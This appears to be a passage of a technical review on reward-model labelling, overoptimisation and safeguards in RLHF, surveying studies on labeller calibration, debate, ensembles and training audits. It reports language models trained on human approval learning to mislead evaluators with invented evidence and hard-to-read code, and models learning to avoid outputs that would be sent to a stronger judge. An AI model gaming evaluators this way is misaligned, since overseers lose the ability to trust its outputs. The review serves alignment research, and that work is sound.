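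k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Here p is the probability the reward model gave to the response people chose. The team added eight new pairs for each mistake, four for each correct prediction at 60%, and one for each correct prediction at 95%. Language models labelled these pairs after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team then added more data without human labellers, mostly keeping pairs whose labels matched the reward model's predictions and using language models to judge the rest.

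The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An experimental version that was also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. This suggests that pairs removed by a filter can still be useful once their labels are corrected.

Liu and colleagues did not compare error-targeted pairs with an equal number of random ones, so it isn't clear how much of this came from targeting the reward model's errors. They tested the parts of one round separately, but on a random sample of new pairs. Filtering these with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9. Filtering by people gave 2.3 points over the starting model. The method also treats the human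 labels as correct, so it can't find the kinds of pair that the labellers get wrong.

The labelling procedure made a large difference. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer would need raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain was 3.2 points with the full procedure, which required labellers to check factual claims with a search engine and run code with an AI assistant. Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain probably isn't.

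### Feeling sure and being right

Filtering by confidence assumes that people are more often right when they feel sure. To check this, a developer can give labellers cases with known answers and ask them how likely each of their verdicts is to be right. If the labellers are well calibrated, about 90% of their "90% sure" verdicts will be correct. The test cases have to be as hard as the ones the labellers will judge, and should include persuasive wrong answers.

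In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with 106 people. Each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, gave a new probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

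People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped somewhat. But they ended up right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, about the same as if they had accepted every answer unread, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support, which is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study can't show how experts would behave, because it had only 12 wrong answers and its participants mostly lacked relevant training, but they are a fair model of labellers facing cases beyond their competence.

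An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had seemed more encouraging, because people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and were most accurate when they sent none. This suggests that many answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

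Accepting a model's answer whenever a person doesn't know their own can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives 55% accuracy. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses the model's answers instead of guessing, accuracy rises to 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82%, although nobody has checked any of the model's answers. On the questions the person can't answer, accuracy is still the model's 70%.

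The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions might prompt more messages anyway, and the pattern didn't appear in questions about long stories. Still, a developer who tests a way of helping labellers should compare it with accepting the AI's answer, and report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

### When training makes wrong answers persuasive

Labellers' confidence may become less reliable once a language model has trained on their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that 7-billion-parameter language models gave before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

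The rewards were imperfect in different ways. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general chat preferences. For the programming problems, a solution earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
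|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. On the reading task, people gave 100% confidence to more of the wrong answers, often because the model had invented evidence or picked misleading passages. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. A filter that keeps only confident labels would keep many of these mistakes. The confidence figures are rough, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50%.

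In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made that paper's training unrealistic and easy to exploit. On the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not reward correct answers. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

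The critics reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, but supplied full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to over 70% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy rose only slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment.

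The original team replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate, since real evaluators also lack time to read long sources. It also pointed out that nothing in the training explicitly rewarded deception, and that many developers have to shorten inputs.

The critics seem right that this was not ordinary training, so the figures are a poor estimate of how much RLHF usually misleads people. But the evaluators did approve more of the wrong outputs. A reward model without access to the evidence is a reasonable stand-in for labels on cases the labellers aren't competent to judge, so the experiment is a useful warning about those cases.

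### Experts, time and practice

The most direct remedy is to ask someone who knows more. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and had experts confirm that the solutions were correct or mark the errors. On some of these tasks, experts were better at finding flaws than the best models the team tested. Those models are now well over a year old, so a developer should repeat the comparison before paying for experts.

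Asking labellers to mark the error in a flawed solution also shows whether they rejected it for the right reason. A labeller who rejected it for the wrong reason looks correct if only the verdict is checked, but may misjudge the next solution.

Giving labellers more time is less dependable. Participants in *Confirmation Bias* did no better than GPT-4, even with twenty minutes of research per question. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, that large increases in the time people took didn't consistently make them more accurate. Extra time probably helps most when it lets a labeller run a decisive check, such as executing a program.

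Practice and voting helped in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time at first, and the majority vote of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained experience, individuals were right 82.7% of the time. Some of that improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

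### Showing labellers an AI's work

An AI system can also point out possible flaws and let a person judge them. *FindTheFlaws* cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques from a language model. But summaries are fairly easy to check against their source, so a false criticism does less harm than it might in surgery or law.

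Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing people the work of an AI fact-checker. They focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of these. People's accuracy improved significantly overall only when they saw the AI's search results together with quotations from the sources. With this evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference.

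Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. With more practised raters, seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy.

Shi and colleagues found a similar problem across eight datasets on topics such as deception, unsafe actions by AI agents and factual accuracy. Three people judged each of 3,957 items in each of three conditions: without help, with three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, or with Gemini dividing the task into parts and filling in those it was confident about.

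| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where that AI was wrong, alone | Accuracy where that AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – | – |
| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task in parts | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall figures don't show the large drop in useful corrections. The conditions may have differed in other ways, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. But a reward model trained on assisted labels like these would learn more of the AI's mistakes. Weighting the labels by confidence might make this worse, since people who worked through the task in parts also reported more confidence. Asking people for a verdict before showing them any advice is a sensible precaution, though the experiment didn't test it.

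### Sending each case to a person or an AI

Instead of helping people with every case, a developer can let an AI label those it is confident about and send the rest to people. The gain over using the AI alone is simple to calculate:

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Jain and colleagues measured the AI fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often its verdicts agreed. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, about 15% of the total. The people's majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, nearly 11 points better than the fact-checker, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence, they were right on 84.5%, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

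Both results probably look a little better than they should. The researchers chose a threshold that worked well on the same sentences, and some of the people who saw the evidence had taken part before, so they had more practice. In the later round, practised raters working without help brought the overall figure to 90.3%.

Results from broader sets of tasks are less promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, which limits the possible gain from any method of choosing between them.

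Choosing between model and human answers could have improved accuracy more in the data from Shi and colleagues. The Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of items and unaided people on 62.5%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would score 78.0%. The team tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best rule for each combination picked in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

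The confidence measures weren't good enough at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters had an AUROC of only 0.64. That also matters for confident-only data, because developers often use agreement to filter it. Adjusting the scores to improve their average calibration didn't necessarily make them better at identifying errors.

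If people label only the cases the AI is unsure about, they never see the ones where it is confidently wrong, so a developer should also send them a random sample of the confident cases. A developer can also use the AI's confidence to decide which cases go to a stronger judge during optimisation, but the language model may then learn to produce outputs that don't get sent to that judge.

### Debate

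In debate, AI systems argue about an answer and a less capable judge decides. The hope is that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether debate gives better reward labels, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic.

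The table gives the gain in macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict in a debate had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 98% |
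| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

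Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two cases where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A developer can test for both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so using a single independent critique saves effort.

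Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment measured label quality without training anything on the labels. All the judges were AI models, and the evidence from people is weaker. Jain and colleagues showed raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, and this neither helped nor hurt. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the AI and 75% for the AI alone.

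Debate may also work less well on harder questions. *FindTheFlaws* points out that an AI system might know an answer through pattern recognition that it can't put into words. If a wrong answer is easier to defend, training on debates could favour it.

### Errors on the questions a debater selects

Longer debates break a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer them. Even if people rarely answer these smaller questions incorrectly, a trained debater can steer the debate towards the ones they get wrong.

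Suppose people get 100 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 60 of those errors fall within a narrow group of 100 questions, and a debater learns to steer towards that group, the error rate on the questions that decide the debate is 60%. Asking more people doesn't help, since the majority would usually be wrong on those questions too.

Such questions also arise outside debate. Reinforcement learning can lead a language model to produce outputs that people misjudge, and choosing cases that the reward model judges badly may also select for cases that people judge badly. An error rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the labels are on the selected ones.

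In 2025, researchers at AISI proposed a rule to make debate withstand errors in people's answers. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to a small fraction ε of the total, and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. If people are wrong on no more than ε of the questions, Bob can replace all the wrong answers. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that holds up whichever small set of answers is wrong.

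In the example, with ε at 1%, Bob could replace the answers to all 100 questions in the narrow group. Alice would lose if her case depended on those answers, so she would need another argument. The drawback is that debaters also lose when they defend true statements whose only support comes from a few questions that people would have answered correctly.

Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so the researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether Bob rejects people's answer to each question that comes up. Sampling other questions would show whether the copy rejects too many answers. But the copy would have to anticipate a great deal before the debate begins, and the researchers had not found a way to build it up as the debate goes along.

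Deciding which questions ε refers to is harder. If it refers to ordinary questions, Alice has no chance in a debate that uses only the narrow group, because Bob can replace every answer. Something similar could happen on any specialised topic, since all its questions together may make up less than 1% of ordinary ones. If ε refers to the questions that come up in debates, the rule's assumption is false in this example, because people get 60% of those questions wrong.

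It is also unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Larger teams with more expertise and time could recheck a sample, but they would miss any errors they also make themselves. As a fallback, the researchers raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. This sets ε by how much error the task can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

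## Using the reward model where it has no training data

Even with better labels for hard cases, a reward model will have to score many outputs unlike anything in its training data. Its mistakes on these outputs go uncorrected, because training only corrects mistakes on the kinds of output that have labels.

Training a language model to get high scores from the reward model makes these mistakes matter more, because the language model learns to give fewer of the good answers that the reward model underrates and more of the bad answers that it overrates.

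### A rare error in best-of-n selection

Suppose the reward model badly overrates 1% of a language model's responses, such as medical answers that cite invented studies. If a developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the n is badly overrated is 1 − 0.99^n, or 63% for n = 100.

Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores these responses perfectly. It gives responses of the overrated type a score of 5, but their true reward is −2.

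| Responses per prompt | Chance of an overrated one | Average score of the chosen response | Its average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 26% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

True reward peaks at about 13 responses per prompt and then falls, while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation.

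*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same mechanism in a proof. If the starting model gives an overrated answer with probability at least 3/N, more than 95% of sets of N samples will contain that answer. In the problem constructed for the proof, the loss is at least proportional to the reward model's typical error times √N, so quadrupling N doubles this minimum loss.

An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. That depends on whether its errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

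### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

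best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets the early improvement and b sets the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO, which has no separate reward model.

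In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly.

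They also prove an upper limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the probability that any given response is relevant to a new prompt. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 doesn't raise the limit on the gain. For a topic with p = 0.00001, the logarithm is only 1.9. The limit is zero if p is zero, however large the dataset.

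Based on the formula, a KL limit that suits well-covered topics may be far too loose for topics in the coverage gap. Real reward models can do better than this simplified model because responses share features. But Aouad and colleagues tested on prompts with a similar mix of topics to the training prompts, so they didn't measure how quickly quality falls on topics that a filter has removed.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

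Some of a reward model's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. If the model has seen no labels about drug interactions, a few hundred from pharmacists could greatly reduce its uncertainty there. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement that remains however much data a developer collects. For example, ten thousand more votes on the gold and silver necklaces might still split evenly.

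Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, indicates where a reward model has a coverage gap. A predicted preference near 50% is a poor indicator, because the model should also predict about 50% for a well-covered pair that is nearly tied, and it can predict 95% for a pair unlike any it has seen. Some reward models learn the spread of opinion from split votes, but this mainly measures disagreement between people.

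Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would miss errors that labellers made confidently and often. If they approved many persuasive wrong answers, the training data covers such answers well, and the reward model's high certainty that people will approve of more is justified. The safeguards below that rely on uncertainty share this weakness.

### Staying close to the starting model

The usual safeguard is the drift penalty:

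objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

In the example above, the optimal model under this objective would give the overrated type of response 97% of the time when β is 0.5, 48% when β is 1 and 10% when β is 2. But the stronger penalty also lowers the average true reward of its ordinary responses, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, because it applies equally to good and bad changes.

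Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the harm from a reward model's errors depends exponentially on those errors. Overrating a response by 2 multiplies its weight in the trained model, before rescaling, by about 7 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.5.

Their work also lets a developer compare values of β before any training. The developer draws responses from the starting model, gets a trusted quality rating for each, and weights each rating by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. The weighted average minus the plain average estimates the gain in true quality. In their experiments, estimates of reward typically settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but small values of β needed more. Trusted ratings on that scale are expensive, and the estimate misses any failure that doesn't appear in the sample.

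Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the drift penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Staying close to the starting model helps only if that model behaves acceptably where the reward model has no training data.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

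An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for spread:

reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

The table shows invented scores from five reward models, with λ at 0.5.

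| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by two models | 5, 5, 1, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using the lowest score or applying the penalty catches the error that two of the five models make, but no way of combining the scores catches the error that all five make.

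Coste and colleagues used a gold model in place of people and deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising the spread of their scores prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the two successful methods also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

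Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models five times. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time, on both summarisation and helpfulness.

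Ensembles of reward models that differed in pretraining worked best. With the largest reward models, on summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection beat the starting model 90% of the time using such an ensemble, compared with 87.3% using an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% using a single reward model.

But some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. After an assistant was trained for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. A summarization model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

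Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training only on cases where humans feel sure probably makes this worse, because every member is missing the same cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, in theory, adding members averages out independent errors but leaves any shared bias in place.

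Reward models can give very different scores while agreeing on every preference, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. A developer should therefore measure disagreement on margins, the differences in score between two responses to the same prompt, or put the scores on a common scale during training, as Eisenstein and colleagues did.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, introduced PURM, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The probability that people prefer one response to another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both distributions. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

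reward = mean − λ × u

where u is the average overlap between this response's distribution and those of other responses. Overlap ranges from 0 for distributions that are completely separate to 1 for identical ones.

Uncertainty was 48–110% higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. In reinforcement learning, quality began to fall after about 3,000 steps with PURM and about 1,500 with an ordinary reward model, and it peaked higher with PURM. However, the measure of quality was another reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data, so it may have been unreliable in the same areas.

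Under the overlap measure, a wildly overrated response could get almost no penalty unless its standard deviation is also large. With standard deviations of 1, a response with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1 with them, but one with a mean 5 points higher has an overlap of only 0.04. PURM's uncertainty also rises when researchers randomly flip more of the training labels, up to half of them, so a high value doesn't necessarily indicate a coverage gap.

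*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the influence of a reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when human annotators do. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but it was tested in a very artificial setting, without language models. The agents moved around grids or controlled simulated robots, and three synthetic annotators stood in for people.

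The method assumes that reward errors tend to be larger where disagreement is greater. This assumption fails if everyone approves the same wrong answer. Lowering rewards where humans disagree could also discourage good answers to contested questions, even when the reward model has plenty of data on them. Where the reward model lacks training data, it seems better to penalise only the uncertainty that more data would remove.

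### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Instead of lowering an uncertain reward, a developer can get a second opinion. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare two responses directly. It calculates

margin = g / u, where u = √(1 + λv)

The reward model's margin for a pair of responses is divided by u, a number that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. If u is 1.4, a margin of 2 shrinks to 1.43, and the predicted preference falls from 88% to 81%. When u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

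The experiment is relevant because its training data were the 7,118 pairs left in HelpSteer2-Preference after its strict filtering. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the system sent the judge either the most uncertain pairs or random ones.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench: uncertain | RewardBench: random | RM-Bench: uncertain | RM-Bench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
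| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked clearly better than sending random ones, though the judge took longer on them. The method still missed many errors. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, accuracy was 65.3% when about 44% of all the benchmark's pairs went to the judge, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone.

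Sending uncertain pairs to the judge gave only a small benefit in reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when 18% of pairs were selected for the judge by uncertainty, and 28.5% when a similar number were selected at random.

The judge also has to be right about the cases in the gap, and a developer can check this only where answers are available. The system converts any verdict other than a tie into a probability close to 0 or 1, which produces a large margin. If the judge picks a winner in a pair that people disagree about, the system could replace an uncertain margin with an overconfident one.

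### Labelling the trained model's own outputs

New labels can correct reward model errors that the other safeguards only help avoid. After some reinforcement learning, the developer collects labels on the language model's latest outputs, retrains the reward model on them and resumes training the language model. The reward model's training data then includes the outputs that reinforcement learning has made common.

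Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit of labelling in several rounds. If k rounds divide the total distance d equally, the final gold score is b × d × log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

In later simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly found that overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three and the problem never disappeared completely. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing returns from repeated retraining.

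In these simulations, the gold model could label every output, but people may skip the strange ones or be fooled by them. If the developer applies the same confidence filter in every round, the filter may again remove the new outputs that most need labels, so the choice of cases and labellers matters as much as the number of rounds.

### Telling the model how its output was judged

Evaluation-conditioned training keeps the flawed feedback but adds to each training prompt a description of the kind of evaluator that will judge the output. When the language model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will extrapolate. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested this in two small experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*.

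In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant, naming the slant in each prompt. They then asked it for articles under the label "UNBIASED". An automated judge rated 64.8% of these even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%, so correct labels prevented a little under half of the drop seen without labels.

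In the other experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied from 0.5 to 1.5, while the reward for correctly disagreeing was always 1. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers set this to 0%, a level not used in training, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to learn the behaviour.

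In the addition experiment, correct disagreement earned more than agreement whenever the reward for wrongly agreeing was below 1, and the label indicated when it was. For cases that nobody is competent to judge, there might be no examples where correct disagreement earns more. A developer could try labels such as "judged by a layperson" and "judged by a pharmacist", but these experiments don't show whether a model could extrapolate from them to an evaluator better than any pharmacist. The developer also has to know what the flaws in the feedback are to describe them.

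### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign of trouble is reward rising while human-judged quality falls. To check for this, a developer should regularly have trusted judges compare the latest outputs with those from an earlier version on the same prompts, without seeing the reward model's scores. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so detecting small declines requires a larger sample.

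The audit needs separate results for topics in the coverage gap. Suppose 5% of prompts are in the gap. If the new version wins 60% of comparisons elsewhere but only 30% in the gap, it still wins 58.5% overall.

An automated auditor should not be trained on the same preference data as the reward model it checks. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, one trained on the same data as their reward models and one that was not, and the second revealed more overoptimisation. A specific measure of quality can also show that a rising score is misleading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which a new prompt raised a model's score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the model got no better at identifying defects precisely.

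The other main sign is a growing share of outputs unlike the labelled data. Simple counts of length, lists, refusals, copied text and specific claims can reveal this. The developer should compare them with counts for both the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Such a count would have clearly shown the jump from 8% to 50% of answers with lists, even though every reward model in the ensemble rewarded it.

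For less obvious changes, a developer can measure distance from the training data, for example with the u that Xu and colleagues calculate. The developer could set a threshold that 5% of held-out labelled pairs exceed, then track what share of new output pairs exceed it. A rise to 20% would be a reason to stop and read some of those pairs. A later fall isn't necessarily reassuring, since PURM's uncertainty rose and then declined during training.

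Growing disagreement between reward models is another useful signal, especially if they have different pretraining. The developer should keep at least one of them for monitoring and never use it as a reward. If these signs appear, the developer can return to the last version that passed the audit and collect labels on the new kinds of output. Adding the warning measure to the reward would be risky, because training would then favour outputs that don't trigger it, whether or not they are good.
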